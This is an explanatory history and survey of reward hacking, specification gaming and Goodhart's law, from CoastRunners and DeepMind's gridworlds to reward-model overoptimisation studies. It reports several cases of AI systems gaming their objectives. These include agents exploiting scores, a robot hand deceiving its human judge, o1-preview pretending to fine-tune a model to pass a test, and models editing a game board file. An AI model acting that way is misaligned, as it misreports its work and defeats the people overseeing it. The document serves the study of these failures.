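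Some of the first readers missed that the term was supposed to be broader than wireheading. OpenAI's summary put the two words side by side. The day after the paper appeared, Krakovna (2016) wrote in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* of "reward hacking (also known as wireheading)", and expected it to happen by default unless designers found ways to guard against it. Evolutionary researchers later used the same gloss. But if the two words mean the same thing, the robot that tips over bins isn't reward hacking, since it never touches its counter.

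Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by DeepMind researchers, separated the cases again. It kept reward hacking as the general term for an agent getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. One kind is reward gaming, where the reward function itself is wrong, as in the example of tipping over the bin. The other is reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by reprogramming the counter.

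### The boat race

In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark published the kind of example the paper had lacked. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

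The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was 20 percent higher than human players' and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei don't say how many people or runs they compared.

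A learning algorithm that compares total scores will prefer circling the lagoon even if it earns only slightly more than following the course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat on the course hits 15 targets a minute, while a boat in the lagoon hits three targets per circle and takes ten seconds to complete each one. The circling boat hits 18 targets a minute, or 20 percent more, and the score doesn't reflect its failure to finish the course.

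The game's designers chose a reasonable score for human players, who already wanted to win the race, and among them it probably does pick out the better ones. The agent did not have that goal. In the 2016 paper's terms, this is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure correlates with success until something optimises it strongly. The boat's route resembles the bicycle's, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their own faulty bonus, while the OpenAI researchers used a score that someone else had designed for another purpose.

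The boat soon became the standard example of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues used it in their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites both the boat and the collection of evolutionary anecdotes as examples of reward functions that wrongly reward undesired behaviour. Manheim's list of names for this family of failures begins with Clark and Amodei's phrase "faulty reward functions" and also includes Goodhart's law and reward hacking.

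Timing was probably one reason. Deep reinforcement learning was the most exciting part of the field in 2016, and the boat was steered by a trained agent of that kind, whereas the earlier paper had offered an imaginary robot and a circuit from 2002. The case is also unusually easy to understand. Anyone can see that a burning boat going round in circles isn't winning a race, and the score shows that the agent was doing very well by the standard it was trained on. Nothing had malfunctioned, so a sceptic couldn't blame a broken simulator, as one could with Sims's swimmers. OpenAI also linked the post to the paper, which gave anyone citing the concept an example to use.

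The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it comes from one game and Clark and Amodei don't report how often agents in the rest of the benchmark did anything similar. It does show that a trained agent could beat human players on the stated measure while failing at the obvious task, which the June paper hadn't been able to document. Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but used it to illustrate the general problem that people often can't write down exactly what they want.

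They suggested three ways to avoid such failures besides writing rewards more carefully. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. It could learn from many other racing games that finishing is usually the goal. Or a person could watch and evaluate its attempts, and they thought very little of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. They also described ways a learned reward could fail. An agent that had played many games with only a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly infer that leaving the road never matters much. And a neural network that supplied the reward might score some situations highly for no reason a person would recognise.

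## The DeepMind researchers' list and the term specification gaming

In November 2017, eleven months after OpenAI published the boat race, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind rebuilt it on a grid. It was one of nine small environments in which an agent moves one cell at a time, usually for at most 100 steps. Each environment has a reward function and a hidden performance function, which scores what the researchers wanted. An environment poses a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical, because the agent may still fail even when it is rewarded for the right thing.

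In one robustness test, the agent trains in a world with a bridge over a lake of lava, then faces a version where the bridge has shifted by one cell. Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which averaged −78.5 and −72.5 points in the test and sometimes ran straight at the lava. Falling into lava lowers the agent's reward, so the agent has an incentive to do better, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. Leike and colleagues therefore suggested that specification problems should come first.

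Two of the environments are about reward gaming. In the boat race, the boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point every step. Stepping off an arrow and back on takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so a boat that does this for all 100 steps ends with 50. Sailing properly around the track also earns 50, so the reward neither favours nor penalises the cheat. The performance function counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, which gives the boat that steps back and forth a score of roughly zero. Leike and colleagues noted that the reward was not potential-based and cited the 1999 shaping theorem, which the 2016 safety paper had left out.

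In the other environment, which grew out of a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord, the agent waters tomatoes and gets reward for every plant that looks watered. Each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, so if the agent never watered them, half would be dry after about 23 steps. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that stands there has it over its head and sees every plant as watered. The bucket is a version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

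Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. In both environments, A2C and Rainbow earned high reward but performed badly at the intended task. They moved back and forth on one arrow in one environment and wore the bucket in the other. This was expected, since neither algorithm has any defence against a wrong reward.

Leike and colleagues also addressed the complaint that such tests are unfair because an agent can't tell from the reward alone whether the bucket is a cheat or an ingenious sprinkler that waters everything at once. They replied that rewards in real projects will be wrong too, and that they wanted agents to follow the spirit of an objective. To do that, an agent needs information beyond the reward, such as human feedback about states it isn't in.

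In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the same grids. Their prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, and episodes lasted at most 50 steps.

| Model | Boat race: reward | Boat race: performance | Tomatoes: reward | Tomatoes: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
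| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The tomato results look like gaming, because three of the models collected far more reward than their plants justified. The boat race results are harder to interpret as gaming. Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini as stuck in an exploit, stepping on and off one arrow, but it earned only 9.4 points, while a boat that sails properly for 50 steps earns about 25. The model that completed laps had both the most reward and the best performance. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its performance from −9.1 to 22.0, so part of the problem was that it didn't know the task. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the reward, which widened the gap between reward and performance.

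### Thirty examples and a form

Victoria Krakovna, one of the eight people who built the gridworlds, posted the list of specification gaming examples on a personal blog on 2 April 2018 and copied it to LessWrong. Nothing documents how Krakovna chose the name, but the gridworlds paper had already used the terms "specification problems" and "reward gaming".

Krakovna described the category as "somewhat vague" and limited it to clear hacks, leaving out solutions that were merely poor. The category covered reinforcement learning agents that hack their reward and evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness function. In the copy of the post in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, the words "hacking the reward function" link to the 2016 safety paper. Krakovna thus treated reward hacking as the reinforcement learning version of a wider category.

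The 2016 paper had also used evolved circuits as examples, so joining the two fields was only partly new. The new term was more useful for describing systems with no reward in the usual sense. CycleGAN, a neural network system that turns aerial photographs into street maps and back, is trained to make the recovered photographs closely match the originals. It learned to hide details of the photograph in the map, where people couldn't see them. No agent was collecting reward, but the system met its specification while defeating the purpose. The term also avoided the old confusion between reward hacking and wireheading.

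The first reader to comment on the blog post objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user intends and chooses to follow the instructions literally anyway. The objection is fair for most entries on the list, including the tower of blocks that fell instead of walking, because those systems had no knowledge of what people wanted them to do.

Krakovna built the list mostly from other people's collections. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and long-time contributor to LessWrong, had gathered many cases on a web page. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, had included some in a February 2018 blog post about the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning. Lehman and colleagues had released their evolutionary anecdotes in March, and another researcher, Catherine Olsson, had also collected examples. The list started with 30 entries, and readers submitted 20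 more through an online form. Krakovna estimated that creating and maintaining it to that point took about ten hours.

A copy of the *Specification Gaming Examples* spreadsheet, whose newest case dates from 2021, has 62 entries and a column for credits. Twelve entries credit Lehman and colleagues, ten credit Branwen, and Irpan and Olsson have two each. Two more cite the evolutionary collection as their original source. The bicycle and the soccer robot both came through Branwen, so the reward shaping stories reached the list through a web page rather than the safety papers. Two entries link to Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Examples of AIs behaving badly*, so the forum supplied few cases directly, though many of the list's readers came from there.

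### What the entries are

A later copy on GitHub, under the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries, the newest from 2023. It labels each case with the kind of system involved, and sorting the cases by label and by the date of the original source gives this picture:

| Kind of system | Before 2016 | 2016 or later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary computation | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning, including learned rewards | 3 | 26 | 29 |
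| Language models | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Other | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 44 | 69 |

The totals for evolution and reinforcement learning are nearly equal, and would be closer if the soccer robot, which the copy labels as reinforcement learning, came from Andre and Teller's genetic programming. But the evolutionary cases tend to be older. Evolutionary computation accounts for 19 of the 25 cases from before 2016, and reinforcement learning for three: the bicycle, the soccer robot and a Lego robot from 2004. Peter Vamplew's Lego robot could go forward, turn left or turn right, and was rewarded for staying on a path. It learned to reverse along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, which let it avoid the curve ahead.

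When Amodei and colleagues named reward hacking, most of the cases already recorded that would later appear on the list came from evolutionary algorithms. The surge in reinforcement learning cases after 2016 has at least two explanations: far more people were training such agents, and those who saw an agent cheat now had a name for the behavior and a place to report it.

Some of the seven language model entries fit the term better than others. One is plainly gaming, a summariser that produced gibberish because its training rewarded only ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Another is Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening a user, where the copy gives the misspecified goal as outputting the most likely next word. It is hard to see how the threat served that goal, and "badly behaved" seems a better description than "gaming". The list has grown since this copy was made, and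 now includes a case from the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes only pretended to fine-tune a model in order to pass a test.

### The brick that the robot flipped

The best-known entry after the boat race comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. The basic reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. Because this reward was so sparse, Popov and colleagues also designed shaping rewards for the stages along the way. With these and other improvements, the arm learned the whole task in under 10 million steps, equivalent to less than ten hours on 16 real robots.

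The flipped brick was a mishap during the work that led to that result. Popov and colleagues, quoted in Wikipedia's *Reward hacking*, explain that the agent flipped the brick because it got "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

Krakovna and colleagues used this case as the main example in DeepMind's April 2020 article. In their account, the goal was to stack a red brick on a blue one, and the agent's reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. If the bricks are 2 cm tall, the bottom face is at height 0 when the red brick stands on the table and at 2 cm when it is on top of the blue one. But the bottom face is also at 2 cm when the red brick lies upside down on the table, and turning a brick over is much easier than stacking it.

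Krakovna and colleagues wrote that a better specification would require the top face of the red brick to be above its bottom face, which rules out the flip, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They used the case to argue that even a simple final outcome is hard to describe completely.

According to Popov and colleagues, though, the error was in a bonus for a partial step, and their reward for a finished stack would have given a flipped brick nothing. This makes it a case of bad shaping, like the bicycle. The 2020 article instead gives the boat race as its example of bad shaping, although the boat was collecting the game's own score. Both agents exploited their rewards, but the article puts the two best-known examples under each other's headings, so a designer could easily learn the wrong lesson from them.

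The article also covers rewards learned from human feedback. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Other cases involve simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues argued that the underlying fault in these cases is a wrong assumption that an agent can exploit, which was their answer to the many readers they expected to dismiss the cases because the real world has no simulator bugs. For example, a city that puts an AI system in charge of its traffic may assume that the routing software has no security holes or, more likely, may never consider whether it does.

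### Gaming and tampering

Collecting the cases also led Krakovna to distinguish reward gaming, where the reward function is badly designed, from reward tampering. She used "tampering" broadly, for exploiting any reward whose implementation was faulty or was part of the world the agent acts in. Her example of gaming was the boat, because the score was a poor definition of racing well. Her example of tampering was the Q*bert bug that gave an evolved network nearly a million points, since the game's designers had defined the scoring sensibly enough but the program didn't implement it correctly.

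Q*bert is an odd example of tampering, since the network only hopped around the pyramid and never touched the code that counted points. Krakovna seems to have noticed the poor fit, and added that nobody yet had a real case of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because the agents of the time could take so few actions. Krakovna saw such a case as different in kind from exploiting a bug.

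Krakovna and colleagues changed the classification in their 2020 article. They put simulator bugs in a separate class and reserved "tampering" for an agent that manipulates the physical form of its objective, which may be a file on a computer or a preference in somebody's head. In their example, a traffic system can satisfy its users by giving good directions, but it can earn the same high reward by nudging them to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

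Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, subdivided tampering into changing the reward function and changing the information that goes into it. They asked when an agent would have an instrumental goal of tampering, that is, when it would tamper in order to get more reward. To answer this, they drew causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what and which parts the agent can control. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes their solutions as removing causal links so that the agent gains nothing by tampering. It also divides tampering into rewriting the code of the reward function, influencing the people who train a learned reward, and manipulating the reward function's inputs.

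Under these later definitions, putting a bucket over the agent's head counts as tampering with inputs, but Leike and colleagues classified it as reward gaming in 2017. The definition had changed, even though Everitt and Krakovna co-wrote both papers. Claims about "tampering" from different years may therefore use different definitions.

### Do fifty loopholes prove more than one?

Krakovna found the list most useful in arguments. People who hear about a single case tend to answer that the designer should just close the loophole, since any one loophole looks obvious in hindsight. Fifty loopholes look much less obvious, so people shown that many can more easily see that this approach doesn't scale.

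Some of the fifty examples have weak sources, and others may not be specification gaming at all. For a program that classified images by their location on the hard drive, the spreadsheet cites a Hacker News comment on an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. The example of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back comes from a tweet that reached the list through a Tumblr blog. The characters in the game *Elite Dangerous* who suddenly had superweapons seem to have got them from a networking fault that merged the properties of different weapons, rather than through optimisation. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent made a key reappear, but this may be a deliberate feature of the game. The 2021 copy records the doubts about both games, but they are missing from the 2023 copy, possibly because whoever made that copy trimmed them.

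Without the four poorly sourced entries, 58 of the 62 remain, so bad sourcing doesn't undermine the argument. The entries are not all independent, since three involve Karl Sims's creatures and five cases of fooled reward models come from two papers. Still, the list includes work from dozens of separate teams.

The list's bigger weakness, which the evolutionary anecdotes share, is that it doesn't show how common specification gaming is. Nobody sends in an agent that did what its designer wanted, so fifty cases could come from a hundred projects or a million.

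Krakovna's argument also has a gap. Fifty projects with one loophole each don't show that closing loopholes fails, because in many of them somebody closed the loophole and the work went on. A single project where new loopholes kept appearing would be better evidence, and the list does contain one. In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents found at least four loopholes. Some stood on boxes and "surfed" them across the floor. Others grabbed a box and ran away with it endlessly, removed ramps from the play area by abusing the physics, or ran at a ramp beside a wall to launch themselves into the air. The other entries do show that competent people regularly fail to see a loophole in advance, and that this happens with more than one method.

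Researchers have since begun to measure how often specification gaming happens. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but one test expects a wrong answer, so a model that passes them all has gamed the specification. Every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and in each pair the later model gamed more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. Because the settings were built to elicit gaming, these rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, but they allow comparisons that a list of anecdotes can't.

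### How far the term has spread

Krakovna was surprised by how widely people used the list, and thought this was partly because it was fun to read. The list also had a standard format, and readers could add to it through a form. One reader found it most useful for explaining the basics of AI risk, because its cases were real, and another called concrete examples a valuable shortcut. Posts on the forum were still linking to it in July 2026.

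The term has since spread beyond AI researchers. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "Specification Gaming" in a heading. Anthropic describes reward tampering as a "more troubling form of specification gaming" and compares it to hacking an employer's payroll to add a zero to your salary. This usage is consistent with Krakovna's early distinction, which treated tampering and reward gaming as two types of specification gaming.

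Other writers have stretched the term. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, applied it to language models that played tic-tac-toe and could edit the file that stored the board. When the prompt encouraged creativity, DeepSeek's r1 gamed the specification in 81 percent of trials and OpenAI's o3-mini in 80 percent. No model did so with a blank prompt. It is debatable whether a model that edits the board has gone against anybody's intention if the person running the game has just asked it to be creative.

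Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write that specification gaming is "sometimes called reward hacking" and cite the 2020 article for it. But they use specification gaming mainly for the behavior of deployed models, and associate reward hacking with what a model learns to exploit during training. Krakovna had instead distinguished the terms by type of system, using reward hacking for specification gaming in reinforcement learning.

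## Goodhart's law from monetary policy to LessWrong and back to machine learning

Krakovna used the list of examples partly to show people how serious a problem Goodhart's law is. The law began as a warning in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. He wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes".

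Suppose a central bank notices that prices tend to rise after bank deposits grow, so it tries to control prices by restricting deposits. Savers and lenders then move their business to institutions that the restriction doesn't cover. The official deposit figure stops growing, but people spend as before, so the figure no longer predicts prices.

Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Versions of Campbell's law date from 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say it arguably came first. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity itself. When the office robot tips over bins, for example, the count of messes stops being informative and the office also gets dirtier.

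The wording most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. She was paraphrasing Keith Hoskin, who had written something very similar a year earlier and called it Goodhart's law. One of her examples was that exams become less useful for distinguishing between students once everyone expects good results.

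Amodei and colleagues quoted Strathern's version almost exactly, with "metric" in place of "measure", so they probably picked up the saying somewhere other than the Goodhart paper they cited. They could have found it almost anywhere, since it was common well outside economics by 2016.

### Wishes, nails and quantilizers

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the same failure in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine that can make unlikely events happen. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you wish for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. Yudkowsky argued that no short wish is safe, because what people want from a rescue depends on many values they wouldn't think to mention.

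*Lost Purposes*, from the same month, is about people. Someone who drives to a shop for chocolate and finds none doesn't keep opening and closing the car door, because opening it was only a step towards getting the chocolate. Yudkowsky thought institutions often keep pursuing steps that no longer serve their purpose, as when schools pursue test results that have little to do with learning.

In March 2010, a LessWrong member called blogospheroid published a post about the law, *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*. It included the familiar story of Soviet factories that made many tiny, useless nails when planners counted nails, and a few giant ones when planners weighed them.

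Jessica Taylor of MIRI offered something more usable for engineers in a 2016 paper on "quantilizers". An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what human workers normally do. It ranks those actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

Suppose the office robot can imitate any of 1,000 recorded shifts by human cleaners, and in one of them a cleaner tipped over bins to look busy. That shift has the highest count, so a maximiser copies it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 shifts, so it tips bins 1 percent of the time. The general guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any kind of harm

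expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, but the base distribution has to be fairly safe already. A smaller q raises scores but weakens the guarantee.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky described "Goodhart's Curse" on the website Arbital, combining Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis. Under the optimizer's curse, anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, because that estimate is probably too high. If ten options are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking option will appear about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful AI searching for high values of a proxy would in effect search for the places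 where the proxy most overstates the true value, even if the two agree almost everywhere else.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, argued on LessWrong that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. He illustrated each with an example from basketball, with height as the proxy and skill as the goal.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
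| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal | Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6 ft 3 in |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship fails | The tallest person on record, at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Changing the proxy directly doesn't change the goal | A team that puts its players in high heels makes them taller but no better |
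| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal exploits the proxy | Would-be professionals lie about their height |

(The high heels were a reader's suggestion. Garrabrant's own causal example was a person who takes up basketball in order to grow.)

The types have different remedies. Causal failures disappear if you only choose among existing players and leave their height alone. For extremal failures, Garrabrant suggested quantilizers, which avoid extreme proxy values, and he illustrated the problem with a geometric example. Suppose a proxy and a goal have a correlation of 0.8, but every possible case lies inside a circle of radius 10 around the average. A proxy value of 5 typically comes with a goal value of about 4, but a proxy value of 10 is possible only at the edge of the circle, where the goal value is 0. If someone examines more cases and keeps the one with the highest proxy value,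 the goal value of that case will rise at first and later fall.

David Manheim replied in the comments that the adversarial type might be the only one Goodhart had meant, and suggested formalising the taxonomy together. This led to the 2018 paper, in which Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They imagine a regulator who can't see the goal and accepts any state of the world where the proxy is above some threshold.

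They split extremal failures into two groups. The regulator's model may be too simple, so that it fits ordinary cases but not extreme ones, or the world may work differently at the extremes. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Their causal examples include a company that builds so many windmills that they slow the wind, and a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning.

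To illustrate the adversarial type, the paper retells a story about colonial India, which it treats as possibly untrue. The British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. The bin-tipping robot does the same with rubbish. The paper also counts the cobra case as a causal failure, because the breeders raise the number of dead cobras without reducing the number of live ones. The types therefore overlap, and the paper says they often occur together.

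*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a LessWrong post, objects that the adversarial type is too broad to be useful and that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories don't match what the earlier authors discussed. But this mismatch matters little to an engineer who wants to know why a proxy failed.

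### Why a score of 4 can mean 2

The regressional case has simple mathematics. Let the proxy be

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is noise that has nothing to do with V. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same variance. Somebody finds an option with U = 4, and wants to know what V to expect.

V and X have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so when the total is 4, their expected values must be equal. They must also add up to 4, so each is 2. The proxy therefore overstates the expected true value by a factor of two, although the noise is zero on average.

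If the variances differ, each part gets a share of the total in proportion to its variance:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

A score of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.6 if the noise has one ninth the variance of the true value, but only 1 if the noise has three times the variance of the true value.

A higher score still implies a higher expected true value. In the equal case, a score of 6 implies an expected true value of 3, so the best policy is to pick the highest score and expect the true value to be lower. Regressional failure causes disappointment, but it never makes further optimisation harmful. If the true value starts to fall as the proxy rises, something other than regressional failure must be the cause. OpenAI researchers later used this reasoning.

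### The gold reward model

By 2022, developers were training language models with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The prediction then serves as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimize for this reward before the answers get worse. Schulman had also co-written the 2016 safety paper.

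Having people judge the enormous number of answers needed for the obvious experiment would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

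They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the model from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distribution of answers hasn't changed and grows as the new distribution departs from the old one. For best-of-n it is

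KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. (For a quantilizer it is ln(1/q), so by this measure both methods limit how far the optimiser can stray.)

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

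Here α represents the early gain from optimising and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from about 1,400. With 60,000 answers, the gold score falls to 1.16, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. It still fit, which is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could predict the peak for a proxy of a new size. Larger proxies had a smaller β and tolerated more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance.

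A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not exploit the proxy any more, and the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Many developers add a penalty for KL divergence to the reward to prevent over-optimisation. In these experiments the penalty did no more than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

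They then interpreted the curves with the 2018 taxonomy. They proved a version of the regressional formula and noted that the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose if regressional failure were the only effect. The gold score did fall, so either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or there was another mechanism. They attributed most of the decline, and so most of β, to extremal failure. For instance, greater length may always go with higher quality in ordinary answers, and a proxy that learns this will keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. Regressional failure was reflected in α, as the gap between the early rise in the proxy score and the smaller rise in the gold score.

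They expected causal failure to look much like the regressional type in their data. They thought the models of 2022 were not capable of adversarial failure, in which the language model deliberately manipulates the proxy. They warned that their formulas might break down once models became capable of it.

The researchers acknowledged one large gap in the experiment, which is that the gold model is itself an imperfect proxy for people's preferences. The curves show what happens when a small model imitates the larger gold model badly, but they leave out the gold model's own mistakes about what people want.

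### When the damage is severe

Since then, theorists have worked out when over-optimising a proxy merely wastes effort and when it does harm. The result depends largely on how often the proxy is enormously wrong. Errors have a "heavy tail" if extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the highest-scoring options. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly. If the errors follow a power law and have a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation turns negative, so that of two top-scoring options, the one with the higher score is probably worse. They call these outcomes the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. By their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors,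 choosing more narrowly than the top 14 percent can backfire even when the overall correlation is 0.99, and choosing safely from the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed why a KL penalty may not help. Suppose that one answer in a million wrongly receives 1,000 extra points of reward. A model that gives such an answer once in a hundred attempts raises its average reward by about 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Picking the better of two answers produces a larger divergence, 0.19. Now suppose that one answer in a trillion wrongly receives a million extra points. Giving it once in 100,000 attempts also adds about 10 points, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. If the reward errors have a heavy enough tail, a model can get arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the original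 and no more useful.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as you like. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that fooled one of them. The best input they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would raise the KL divergence by more than 13 units and the score by a few hundredths of a point. They concluded that heavy tails are not an obvious problem in such models today but could become one with other sources of reward.

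Independent errors also limit the damage. If the error is independent of the true value, a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold, so selecting on the proxy can lose earlier gains but can never do worse on average than choosing at random. It can do worse only if the errors depend on the true value, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the largest errors favour the worst options and the expected loss has no limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption of independence. They found that dependence doesn't change the type of effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed, but gave an example of over-optimisation with a heavy-tailed error.

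In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent maximising a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes will produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An untrained humanoid robot falls over harmlessly, but a superintelligent one that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to increase that reward. They also proved that a proxy reward containing only a little of this information can still be useful if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises, a result they called Goldilocks' law. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extended version lets similar outcomes share a value, but real preferences probably generalise better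 than either version allows.

The most practical of the recent results returns to the gold model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They argued that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the data justifies raising it by only about 0.7, and beyond that point the developer is mostly optimising the proxy's mistakes. If the data are what holds the model back, 500 times as many comparisons bring only about 40 percent more improvement. The formula fitted the experiments closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did almost as well.

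### How much came from the forum?

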